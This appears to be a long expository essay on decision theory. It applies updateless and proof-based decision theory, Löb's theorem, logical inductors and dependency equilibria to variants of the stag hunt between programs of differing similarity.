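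Suppose both hunters run the same program, and each is equally likely to end up large or small. The program has four possible policies. Hunting stag in both positions gets it 6 or 2.5 with equal probability, an average of 4.25. Hunting hare in both gets it 3. Under either policy that hunts stag in one position and hare in the other, the stag hunter is always alone and the average is 1.5. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore chooses stag in both positions, and the small instance accepts 2.5 when it could have had 3 by hunting hare. As in counterfactual mugging, the agent takes a loss in one position because its policy gains more in another.

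Soares's remark about the role of not updating applies to this hunt. A UDT 1.0 agent that finds itself small also counts the large hunter's payoff at its prior weight. If it treats the large instance's choice as independent of its own, it hunts stag whenever it thinks that instance is more than 35% likely to hunt stag. An agent that chooses a whole policy doesn't need this confidence, but its willingness to accept 2.5 still comes from not updating.

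A small hunter that has updated on its position compares only 2.5 for stag with 3 for hare, so it hunts hare. Stag brings it at most 2.5 even if the large hunter is certain to follow its choice, so an EDT agent that knows it is small and that its partner is a copy hunts hare too. A large hunter that foresees this also hunts hare, and both get 3. Updating therefore lowers the average payoff by 1.25 for a program that is equally likely to fill either role.

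A small hunter that runs a different program, and had no chance of being the large hunter, also prefers hare. This is consistent with following UDT 1.1 exactly, because its prior contains no case in which it gets the 6. For the copies, then, the shared program linked the choices made in the two positions, which is what d measures, and also gave the small hunter a stake in the large hunter's payoff. The ordinary stag hunt needs only the link between choices, since each hunter gets 4 from the stag and neither makes a sacrifice.

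If s is the prior probability of being the small hunter, hunting stag in both positions is worth 6 − 3.5s, which is more than 3 when s is below 6/7, or about 86%. Two hunters with the same code but different priors about their size could therefore choose different policies.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists a related problem among the open questions UDT has raised: "Indexical values are not reflectively consistent." Indexical values refer to the agent's own position, as when a hunter cares only about its own meal. Before it learns its size, such a hunter approves of hunting stag in both positions, but once it knows that it is small, it wants to drop that policy. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, so it has no term for "me", and whoever writes it must decide in advance how much each hunter's meal counts. Dai also writes there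 that he is not sure UDT is on the right track.

### A partner who shares part of the policy

The same issue arises when agents are unsure which of several observers they are. Stuart Armstrong found that a principled approach that solves such problems for identical agents fails for non-identical ones. He proposed anthropic decision theory as a natural extension. He says it has practical benefits but does not claim it is the ideal theory.

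Suppose that in the lopsided hunt a fair coin still assigns the roles, but the partner runs its own program. If the partner hunts stag in both roles regardless of the agent's policy, the agent does best to hunt stag when large and hare when small, which is worth 4.5, compared with 4.25 for hunting stag in both. But if both programs reason this way, the large hunter always hunts stag alone, and hunting hare in both roles becomes the better policy. Hunting stag in both roles, which would give each of them 4.25 if both did it, is therefore not stable between independent programs.

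Suppose the partner adopts the agent's whole policy with probability d, and otherwise hunts stag in both roles. The agent should hunt stag in both roles if d is at least 1/12, or about 8%, because trying to exploit the partner would too often mean being exploited in the same way. If the partner otherwise hunts hare in both roles, d has to be at least 0.71.

The partner might also share the agent's policy for one role but not the other, like the program in Dai's sketch that matches the agent's on only some inputs. Here the inputs are "large" and "small". The table gives the agent's average payoff, where t is the probability that the partner hunts stag in the role where it follows its own rule.

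| Agent's policy (large / small) | Partner shares both rules | Partner shares only the rule for large | Partner shares only the rule for small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag / stag | 4.25 | 1.25 + 3t | 3 + 1.25t |
| Stag / hare | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3t | 1.5 |
| Hare / stag | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 1.25t |
| Hare / hare | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the partner shares only the rule for the large role, the agent should never hunt stag when small, because doing so would lower its payoff by 0.5 each time and would not affect what the partner does when small. The agent should hunt stag when large only if t is above 0.5, but a partner who reasons as the agent does will hunt hare when small, which makes t zero.

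If the partner shares only the rule for the small role, hunting stag in both roles is the best policy for any t above zero. By accepting the small role, the agent secures a partner who accepts it too, which is already worth as much as hunting hare. Anything the partner does as the large hunter can only add to that. So two programs can behave completely differently when large and still cooperate, as long as they share the small-role rule, which requires a sacrifice. Sharing the rule for only one role may therefore be worth nearly as much as sharing the whole policy, or worth nothing, depending on the role.

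### Matching one player's options to the other's

These calculations assume the agent knows which of its partner's options corresponds to its own. Suppose the valley has two exits, east and west, and the hunters catch the stag only if they cover both. The hunters are exact copies who approach from opposite ends and cannot tell which end they came from. If their program names the exits by compass, both choose the same exit and the stag escapes. If it names them "left" and "right", both choose "left", and because they are facing each other they cover both exits. Changing only the labels raises the copies' payoff from nothing to 4.

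*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* presents the general difficulty for superrational reasoning, which assumes that players who are alike will choose alike. In one game, two players each choose heads or tails and win a point each if they match. In another, they win a point each if they differ. Exact copies always win the matching game. In the other game they can do no better than toss a coin, which gives them half a point on average, and they always lose if their random number generators are also identical. Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns one game into the other, so classical game theory treats them as the same game. Under superrational reasoning they are different games. In 2008, commenters on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's weblog discussed a related case, in which two identical reasoners would do best to differ but could be certain of choosing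 alike. One commenter suggested that they should therefore take the better of the two matching outcomes.

Those who replied to the identifiability argument proposed several ways out:

- **Numbered players.** If each player can see whether it is player 1 or player 2, the copies can agree on a policy under which player 1 picks heads and player 2 picks tails. The post's author answered that copies who see different numbers also need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma, so the fix gives up the guarantee that made superrational cooperation attractive.
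- **Signals from the environment.** Players can coordinate on something outside the game, as drivers do with a traffic light. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium. The author suspected that this solution smuggles in the answer, because the signals already come with a meaning attached. The reply was that learning agents can reach such equilibria using only the history of their own play as the signal.
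- **Two different problems.** Computer scientists who study networks of machines distinguish reaching agreement from breaking symmetry, and they do not expect a method for one to solve the other. With communication and independent coin tosses, two copies can break the symmetry by exchanging random numbers of n bits, which differ with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. At ten bits that is 99.9%. The author replied that perfect copies in identical surroundings would send each other identical messages.

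The answer about numbered players is weaker against UDT 1.1 than against a theory that relies on copies acting alike. A UDT 1.1 agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma with a numbered copy considers the policy on which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, that policy yields an average of $500,500, while cooperating in both positions yields $1,000,000, so the agent cooperates in both. It doesn't need a guarantee that the copies will act alike, because both instances adopt the policy with the higher average payoff.

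Visible positions help copies because both consult the same policy. A partner with a different program may divide up the situation differently. If its program sorts hunters by age rather than size, it has no entry for "small", and the agent cannot conclude that they share a rule for that role. Sometimes the agent can use the payoffs to match their options instead. In both stag hunts, only one pair of choices catches the stag, so an agent that knows the payoffs can tell which of the partner's options goes with its own, whatever the partner calls them. In the penny games and at the two exits, two pairings are equally good, so the agent needs some other way to choose.

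UDT 1.1 requires the agent to know how its partner's output relates to its own, but the two outputs need not match. Dai's sketch includes a program that always returns the first bit of the agent's output, and a partner who always did the opposite of the agent would be just as useful at the two exits as a copy is in the matching game. In McAllister's formula, knowledge of the relation has to be in M(f, E), which gives the probability of each outcome for each policy. McAllister notes that the agent does not need the partner's source code if it knows enough to assign these probabilities. Neither he nor Dai specifies how the agent should arrive at them.

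## Dependence that one program can prove about another

An agent could get these probabilities by proving what follows from each of its choices. It then doesn't matter how similar the two programs are. The agent should hunt stag if it can prove "if I hunt stag, my partner hunts stag". That statement may be true of a partner with entirely different code and false of a near copy with one line reversed. Vladimir Slepnev formalized the idea in 2011, and it became known as proof-based UDT.

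### Choosing by proof

The agent has its own code and a program that describes the world, including the partner. Neither involves chance, so any claim about what they return is a claim of mathematics. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are strong enough to express claims about programs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the procedure:

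1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Start with the best payoff. For each option in turn, look for a proof that if the agent chooses it, the agent gets that payoff.
3. As soon as a proof turns up, choose that option.
4. If there is none, move to the next payoff and search again.
5. If the list runs out, choose a default, such as the first option in alphabetical order.

In their version the options are whole policies, but in the ordinary stag hunt they can be stag and hare. When the partner is an exact copy, the agent first looks for a proof that hunting stag gives a payoff of 4. The proof is short because the world program runs the same code twice, so the agent finds it and hunts stag.

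FDT's graph has a node for the agent's algorithm, so whoever draws the graph must recognise that algorithm wherever it occurs in the world. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could do this if its partner's program were written in a foreign programming language or deliberately obscured. In proof-based UDT, this step is part of the proof, since any proof that hunting stag yields a payoff of 4 must establish how the partner's choice relates to the agent's, whatever the partner's code looks like.

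No computer could run the full procedure, because failing to find a proof, however long the search runs, doesn't show that none exists. The agent therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to give a practical algorithm. A program can run a version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length.

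### A partner with different code

Suppose the partner's program has nothing in common with the agent's. It looks for a proof that the agent hunts stag, hunts stag if it finds one, and otherwise hunts hare. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose the agent hunts stag. Its program returns stag only after finding a proof, which takes a finite number of steps.
2. PA can check any finite run of a program step by step, so PA proves that the agent hunts stag.
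3. The partner is looking for exactly this proof, so it finds it and hunts stag.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if the agent hunts stag, the partner hunts stag". The agent finds that proof and hunts stag. The partner then finds the proof it needs and hunts stag too, so each gets 4.

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* presents this arrangement as sufficient for cooperation and identifies its weak point as step 2, which requires the agent to hunt stag only for reasons its partner can check. If the agent hunted stag because an endless search had found nothing, the partner would have no finite run to check and might never find the proof it needs.

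In the earlier arithmetic, a proof that the partner hunts stag if the agent does has the same effect as a dependence strength of 1. Such a proof would also exist for a partner that hunts stag whatever the agent does, where d is 0 and q is 1. The agent cannot distinguish these cases from the proof alone, but it doesn't need to in the stag hunt, because stag is worth 4 in both.

### Two programs that each wait for a proof

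Now suppose each program hunts stag only if it can prove that the other does. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs of this kind, which they called FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It looks equally consistent for both programs to find their proofs and for neither to. If each program instead ran the other's code to see what it would do, neither would finish, because each run would contain a run of the other. The search for proofs might seem to fail too, since each program seems to need a proof about the other's proof about its own proof, and so on.

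The search succeeds because of a result that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that PA proves the statement "if X has a proof in PA, then X is true" only when PA also proves X. So to show that PA proves X, it is enough to show that PA proves this statement.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then X is true". Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves L, and because PA can check that proof, it also proves that L has a proof. Together these give a proof of X, and the theorem assumes that if X has a proof, X is true. So if L has a proof, X is true. This is what L means, so the reasoning is itself a proof of L, and X follows.

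For the two cautious hunters, let X be "both programs hunt stag".

1. PA can read off from the code that if there is a proof that one program hunts stag, the other hunts stag.
2. A proof that both hunt stag would include a proof about each. Each program would find the proof it needs, and both would hunt stag. So PA proves that if X has a proof, X is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
4. Each program finds a proof that the other hunts stag, so both hunt stag.

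Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev. They give the argument for two separate programs because it is "a tidy logical accident" when the two are the same. The argument also works for two proof-based UDT agents of different design. If there were a proof that both hunt stag, each agent would have the conditional it needs, so both would hunt stag. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

Game theorists already had a program that, when players can read each other's code, cooperates only if the partner's code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, provided that both systems prove everything in some common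 system that is strong enough for the argument. For example, one system may include the axiom that PA is consistent and the other the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

Barasz and colleagues also prove, more generally, that when two programs each choose based only on what they can prove about how their partners behave, the outcome depends on the logical conditions under which each cooperates and not on any other feature of their code.

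FairBot is better suited to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with a partner that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before cooperating, that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. In the stag hunt, that extra condition would lower the agent's payoff by 1 against a partner that always hunts stag. FairBot never gets less than 3 in the stag hunt, as long as PA proves nothing false.

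A CDT agent could accept FairBot's reasoning here. If it has proved that its partner hunts stag, it sets p to 1 and hunts stag too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect even if it had proved that its partner cooperates. In a stag hunt, then, Löb's theorem gives the hunters the assurance that Skyrms's hunters lack, without requiring any particular decision theory.

### Which choice needs the proof

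Löb's theorem can lead programs to hunt either stag or hare, depending on which action requires a proof. Barasz and colleagues note that the tie between cooperating and defecting breaks because FairBot requires a proof before it cooperates. Suppose instead that two trusting programs hunt stag unless they can prove that the other hunts hare. The same argument, with hare in place of stag, shows that PA proves both hunt hare. They get 3 each, less than the cautious programs.

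When a cautious program meets a trusting one, the cautious program needs a proof that its partner hunts stag. This means proving that there is no proof that the cautious program hunts hare. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA proved that any statement was unprovable, it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent. The cautious program therefore hunts hare. The trusting program finds no proof of this, for the same reason, and hunts stag alone.

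| Agent's rule | Cautious partner | Trusting partner | Partner that always hunts stag | Partner that always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: stag only on proof that the partner hunts stag | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Trusting: stag unless there is proof that the partner hunts hare | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The cautious rule does at least as well as the trusting one against all four partners. These results assume an unlimited proof search. If programs consider only proofs up to a fixed length, the argument about the mixed pair does not carry over directly, because a long proof can establish that no short one exists. The outcome of the mixed pair's match under this limit was an open problem until *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) resolved it. The paper also formalizes the theory in Lean 4, a language in which a computer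 can check each step of a proof.

The programmer must therefore decide which action requires a proof. In the stag hunt this is easy, because both hunters prefer the same outcome. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives a general recipe, which starts from an equilibrium of the ordinary game, such as both hunting hare, and picks an outcome that is better for some players and worse for none. Each program plays its part in the better outcome if it can prove that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its original equilibrium action. By Löb's theorem, such programs reach the better outcome.

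The programs must first agree on which better outcome to aim for, and the valley's two exits are equally good. Barasz and colleagues list games of this kind as an open problem. The natural versions of FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't solve that game.

### Spurious proofs

In mathematical logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if PA proves that an agent will not hunt stag, it also proves that hunting stag would bring the agent 4, 0, or a million. Decision theorists call such proofs spurious. They are valid, but they give no information about what would happen if the agent hunted stag.

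Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Medium" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. Suppose someone uses proof-based UDT to find that program's best option, and the search considers "Medium" before "High". PA proves that the program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that returning "Medium" yields 3, and the procedure recommends "Medium". The same error can occur in a stag hunt between two programs that always hunt hare. If someone uses the procedure to find the first program's best option, it finds a proof that hunting stag yields 4 and recommends stag, although the second program would still hunt hare. Soares and Fallenstein wonder how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count.

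The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses this case. The agent first looks for a proof that some option brings the best payoff. If PA proved that the agent would not hunt stag, PA would also prove that hunting stag brings the best payoff. The agent would then either hunt stag, contradicting PA, or choose another option for which it had found such a proof. So unless the agent gets the best payoff, PA does not prove that the agent will reject any option, and every conditional the agent relies on is genuine.

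This defence depends on the order of the search. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could mislead a UDT agent, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs a case. A separate module searches for proofs and gives one to the agent. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. In the stag hunt, the module might look only for a proof that if the agent hunts hare it gets 3, and if it hunts stag it gets no more than 3. If the module finds one, the agent hunts hare and gets 3, and the claim about stag is true because the agent does not hunt stag. So the whole claim is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof. The agent therefore hunts hare when paired with an exact copy of itself, and has a valid proof that this is best.

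The usual fix is the chicken rule, which Vladimir Nesov made explicit. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. This would make PA's conclusion false, so if PA proves only truths, it never proves that the agent will avoid an action. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses this rule, after which the agent looks for a proved payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest one. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that this last step can fail when payoffs are arbitrary real numbers, because even an oracle may be unable to determine which of two real numbers is larger. This problem does not arise with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0.

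*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to restate the theory in provability logic, a formal logic for statements about what can be proved. In that form the theory does not need the chicken rule, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length removes the need for an oracle.

Some misleading conditionals survive these repairs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so brings 10. Assuming, as mathematicians do, that PA is consistent, action 1 would pay 10. But if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that action 1 brings 10. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, since the agent's run can be checked in PA. So PA proves its own consistency,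 which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that PA is inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0". Since PA is consistent, the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does not prove that the agent rejects action 1, so such a proof cannot explain the result. The example was aimed at a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant, who had hoped that proof lengths could identify the genuine consequences of an action. Soares and Fallenstein also doubt that logical implication is the right way to work out what would have happened.

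### What the agent has to know

An agent can prove things about its partner's choice only if it knows enough about the partner's program. Barasz and colleagues assume that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, an assumption they call artificial. They also say that even the versions with limited proof searches might need intractably long computations. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results show that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

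Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its partner might be running. At one extreme, the distribution identifies the partner's program exactly. At the other, it reveals nothing, which leaves the ordinary game. In between, a program might know little more than that its partner comes from the same family or company. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged in a standard model of evolutionary selection. The first finding would matter less in the stag hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium even between programs that know nothing about each other, but the second is relevant to which equilibrium the players reach.

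Even an agent with its partner's full code may be unable to prove what the partner will do, because Peano arithmetic may be too weak to settle the question if the partner is itself searching for proofs about the agent. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs, each relying on stronger consistency assumptions than the last. Any program of their general type that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to cooperate with every member past some point in the series, although each member is a variant of FairBot.

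Soares and Fallenstein also count chance as a problem. With the earlier copy that errs one time in ten, hunting stag is worth 3.6 on average. There is no proof that stag brings 4, because the partner may err, but there is a proof that hare brings 3, so the agent hunts hare and gives up 0.6. It would do the same if the partner erred one time in a million. If the problem's description included the odds, the world program could return the average payoff, and the agent could prove that stag brings 3.6. That would not help an agent that is uncertain because it cannot work out what its partner's code will do.

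With a partner who is only partly similar, proof-based UDT therefore works as if d were either 1 or unknown. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a theory for uncertain cases would have to weigh each action by the probabilities that follow from it, which brings back the problem of conditioning on a logical impossibility. One reader of the work on proof-based agents in other games called the approach "increasingly deprecated" in favour of logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

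## Dependence as probability under logical uncertainty

An agent that can prove nothing about its partner's choice may still have good grounds for a guess. Wei Dai's view of logical correlation builds on this by treating the link between two programs as what an agent uncertain about both outputs believes about one given the other. In the stag hunt, the beliefs that *Towards a New Decision Theory* assigns to the agent's "mathematical intuition" reduce to the probability that the partner hunts stag if the agent does, and the probability that the partner hunts stag if the agent hunts hare. The partner's program need not contain the agent's function, and no proof about the program is required.

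The link then depends on whose beliefs are used. An agent that has already worked out its partner's choice assigns that choice probability 0 or 1 regardless of its own action, so there is no link for that agent.

### Uncertainty about a known program

Standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about a program's input, but not logical uncertainty about what a known program returns on a known input. It requires a reasoner to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it believes. The digits of pi follow from the definition of pi, so a reasoner who knows the definition would have to know every digit.

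Yet some probabilities for unknown digits seem better than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit. Anyone who has noticed that the known digits occur about equally often should think it roughly 10% likely to be a 7. At the time, the institute's researchers had one method that learned such frequencies and another that respected the logical relations between statements, but they found it difficult to do both with a single method.

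Two programs can be linked in the same way. Suppose nobody has computed some far-off digit of pi. One program hunts stag if the digit is odd, and another hunts stag if it is 5 or more. The programs compute different functions, and neither affects the other. An observer would first give the second program a 50% chance of hunting stag. The observer should raise this to 60% on learning that the first hunts stag, because three of the five odd digits are 5 or more, and lower it to 40% on learning that the first hunts hare.

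The dependence strength d is the gap between these two figures. In the earlier formula, the partner hunts stag with probability d + (1 − d)q when the agent does and (1 − d)q when it does not, so the difference is d. For the toy hunters, d is 0.2. Dai's view gives d a meaning for any two programs, however different. It can be negative if the partner tends to do the opposite of the agent.

### Prices for logical claims

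*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning such probabilities. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a note that pays $1 if someone proves the statement, and a price of 50 cents means that the reasoner thinks the statement is 50% likely. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices with a strategy that a computer could carry out in polynomial time (roughly, a reasonable number of steps). A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. If the prices failed to reflect a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could keep betting on it, so the prices must eventually reflect the pattern.

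Before a stag hunt, an inductor might set these prices on the four ways the hunt could go:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The prices assign probability 0.50 to the agent hunting stag and 0.40 to both players hunting stag, so the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8 given that the agent does. Stag is therefore worth 3.2, and the agent hunts it. If the prices in the top row were 0.35 and 0.15 instead, the conditional probability would be 0.7, stag would be worth 2.8, and the agent would hunt hare. With the table as it stands, a CDT agent would use the unconditional probability that the partner hunts stag, which is 0.55, so it would value stag at 2.2 and hunt hare.

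Only the top row matters to the stag hunter, because hare yields 3 whatever the partner does. A probability of 0.8 might come from close similarity (d = 0.8 and q = 0), moderate similarity (d = 0.6 and q = 0.5), or no similarity and a partner who tends to choose stag (d = 0 and q = 0.8), and the agent doesn't have to work out which.

Probabilities help with the copy that errs one time in ten, a case where the proof-based agent failed. An agent whose inductor has learned the error rate hunts stag with that copy.

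Conditional probabilities also offer a way around counterpossibles. An agent that is still deliberating does not know what its program will return, so it assigns positive probability to both possible outputs. It can then condition its beliefs about its partner on either output without supposing anything it knows to be impossible.

When the agent grows sure that it will hunt hare, the prices in the top row shrink towards zero, and the ratio between them rests on very little evidence. Agents built on inductors therefore explore, on rare occasions taking an action they don't think best. Suppose two hunters have settled on hare. If they explore on different days, each finds that when it tries stag, its partner hunts hare, so both have good reason to stay with hare. If they explore on the same days, as exact copies with the same inputs would, each finds that when it tries stag, its partner does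 too, so both learn that stag has a payoff of 4 and switch to it.

The criterion limits a trader's total winnings over the life of the market, so any single price may be badly wrong. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to hunters who meet only once.

### Inductors that hunt every day

More is known about logical inductors that play the same game repeatedly. In *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, Alex Appel adapts an older proof about players who learn to predict each other from past play. He shows that inductors of "similar strength" approach correlated equilibria of the single game. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing its own move and how the others tend to play when it makes that move, could gain by switching.

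The stag hunt shows how the proof works. Except on rare days of exploration, the agent hunted stag rather than hare only when it gave its partner at least a 0.75 probability of hunting stag. Inductors are well calibrated in the long run, so among these days, the partner hunted stag on about 80% of those when the agent's probability was 0.8, and likewise for other probabilities. Over all the agent's stag days, then, the partner hunted stag at least 75% of the time, and the agent could not have gained by hunting hare on those days.

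The days when the agent hunted hare are harder to analyze. It chose hare because its partner was less than 75% likely to hunt stag if the agent did, but the record of those days shows only how often the partner hunted stag when the agent hunted hare. Appel treats the two figures as equal by assuming "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit an agent's own move does not shift its probabilities for its opponent's move (that is, d = 0).

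So the theorem leaves out the dependence that would give a hunter a new reason to hunt stag. The correlation in the result comes from the players' shared history, such as a habit of hunting stag on even days and hare on odd ones, and not from one hunter's choice on the day being evidence about the other's. A reader asked Appel whether the assumption provably holds in any non-trivial case, for example between perfectly symmetric players. The assumption fails for exact copies that receive the same inputs, since each one's choice is conclusive evidence of the other's. It also fails when one inductor is strong enough to predict the other's moves.

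Appel notes that every ordinary (Nash) equilibrium is also a correlated one, so the theorem would add little if inductors usually ended up in Nash equilibria. Appel expects that they won't and sketches an example in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. One inductor starts with a rich trader that bets against swerving on even days, and the other has a similar trader for odd days. Each inductor learns which days its opponent will drive straight, and it swerves on those days. The pattern survives after the traders run out of money, because an inductor that drives straight on the wrong day crashes. Appel calls the example contrived and offers no proof.

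For stag hunters, the theorem allows hunting stag every day, hunting hare every day or alternating between the two, and it gives no reason to expect the best of these.

### Two readings of the same pair

Martín Soto argues that correlations of this kind are subjective. Before choosing, a hunter has one belief about what its partner will do if the hunter chooses stag and another about what the partner will do if the hunter chooses hare. The hunter can test only the belief about the option it chooses. If it chooses stag, it can find out what its partner did, but there is no mathematical fact about what the partner would have done if the hunter had chosen hare.

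Two competent agents can therefore study the same pair of programs and reach different probabilities without either making a logical mistake. In the stag hunt, a small difference can change an agent's choice. An agent who thinks its partner is 80% likely to follow values stag at 3.2, while one who thinks its partner is 70% likely to follow values stag at 2.8. If these two agents are paired, the first hunts stag alone and gets nothing, while the second hunts hare and gets 3.

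Soto still thinks some figures are better than others, because beliefs about both branches come from the same general heuristics, and agents can test those heuristics on other questions. He considers two allies who disagree about how strongly a third agent's choice depends on theirs. They could avoid the problem by looking for another plan they agree on, or they could average their figures, but he prefers to compare the heuristics behind the figures. Each ally runs its heuristics on many mathematical questions that neither cares about but whose answers they can check, and both then trust the heuristics that predicted better.

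Suppose the two allies estimate how often programs as similar as theirs and the third agent's make the same choice. One ally's heuristics imply 80%, and the other's imply 70%. They run many comparable pairs of programs that take little compute, and 72% of the pairs make the same choice, so the second ally's heuristics predicted better. If the allies adopt the observed rate, stag is worth 2.88, which is less than hare, so they should hunt hare.

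If the allies are logical inductors, their heuristics are the traders in their markets. They could take the most successful traders from both markets and combine their bets. But a trader may have done well only because its rivals were poor, so Soto thinks it would be better to run one market with all the traders and evidence from both allies, though this takes much more computation. He also warns that if the allies run their heuristics for longer, they may learn the third agent's actual choice, and their own choice would then no longer be evidence about it. Similarly, a heuristic may become good enough to judge two options only by learning that one of them will not happen.

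Soto's method assumes that heuristics which do well on checkable questions will also do well on the branch that nobody can check. He thinks agents make such assumptions all the time, and he assigns only a small probability to there being an objective standard that everyone has overlooked.

### Equilibria of joint belief

Hunters who share a joint belief can ask whether it is stable. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) contrasts them with Nash equilibria: in a dependency equilibrium, each player maximizes its *conditional* expected payoff, which is its expected payoff given that it makes a particular move. Every move that a player makes with positive probability must have a conditional expected payoff at least as high as that of any other move.

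A move with probability zero has no conditional expected payoff, so Spohn defined dependency equilibria as limits of joint probability distributions in which every combination of moves has positive probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players may be almost certain to cooperate, with a tiny chance that both defect and a far tinier chance that only one does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the expected payoff is then nearly $1,000,000 for cooperating and about $1,000 for defecting. This remains true as the small chances approach zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Because the boundary cases are delicate, *Dependency equilibria* (2024) proposes two alternative definitions for them.

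The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium in the stag hunt.

| Pattern of play | Average payoff | Correlated equilibrium? | Dependency equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always hunt stag | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Both always hunt hare | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Both hunt stag on half the days and hare on the rest | 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Each independently hunts stag 75% of the time | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Both hunt stag 60% of the time, and exactly one does otherwise | 3 | No | Yes |

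The alternating hunters fail the test for a dependency equilibrium because each can expect 4 if it hunts stag and 3 if it hunts hare, so neither should ever hunt hare. The hunters in the last row fail the test for a correlated equilibrium because a hare hunter knows that its partner is hunting stag, and it would get 4 by joining in. But for them, hunting stag is evidence that the partner may be hunting hare. The partner is 75% likely to hunt stag if the agent does, so either choice has an expected payoff of 3.

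There are many more patterns like the last one. For any x up to 0.6, both hunters can hunt stag together with probability x, each can hunt stag alone with probability x/3, and both hunt hare the rest of the time. The independent hunters in the fourth row are the case x = 0.5625. In general, Nash equilibria are the dependency equilibria in which the players' moves are independent. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), which studies notions between the two, a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria but a high-dimensional set of candidates for dependency equilibria. Spohn warned that computing dependency equilibria seems "a messy business", according to *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022).

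With so many equilibria, a hunter has little guidance. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) extends a theorem of Spohn's to games in which players are unsure of each other's aims and options. He shows that any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. The outcome where both hunt stag is therefore a dependency equilibrium, because it is better for both than hunting hare. The outcome where both hunt hare is also one, because it is a Nash equilibrium. The hunters can use the concept to check that a joint belief is stable, but they need some other basis for choosing which belief to hold.

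### Distant and merely similar agents

Treutlein models cooperation between partners who will never meet. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from the claim that cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Modern physics suggests that the universe is very large, perhaps large enough to hold many other civilizations. Some of their inhabitants may reason much as humans do but care about different things. If humans give some weight to these agents' values, they gain evidence that the agents give some weight to human values. Treutlein and others call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

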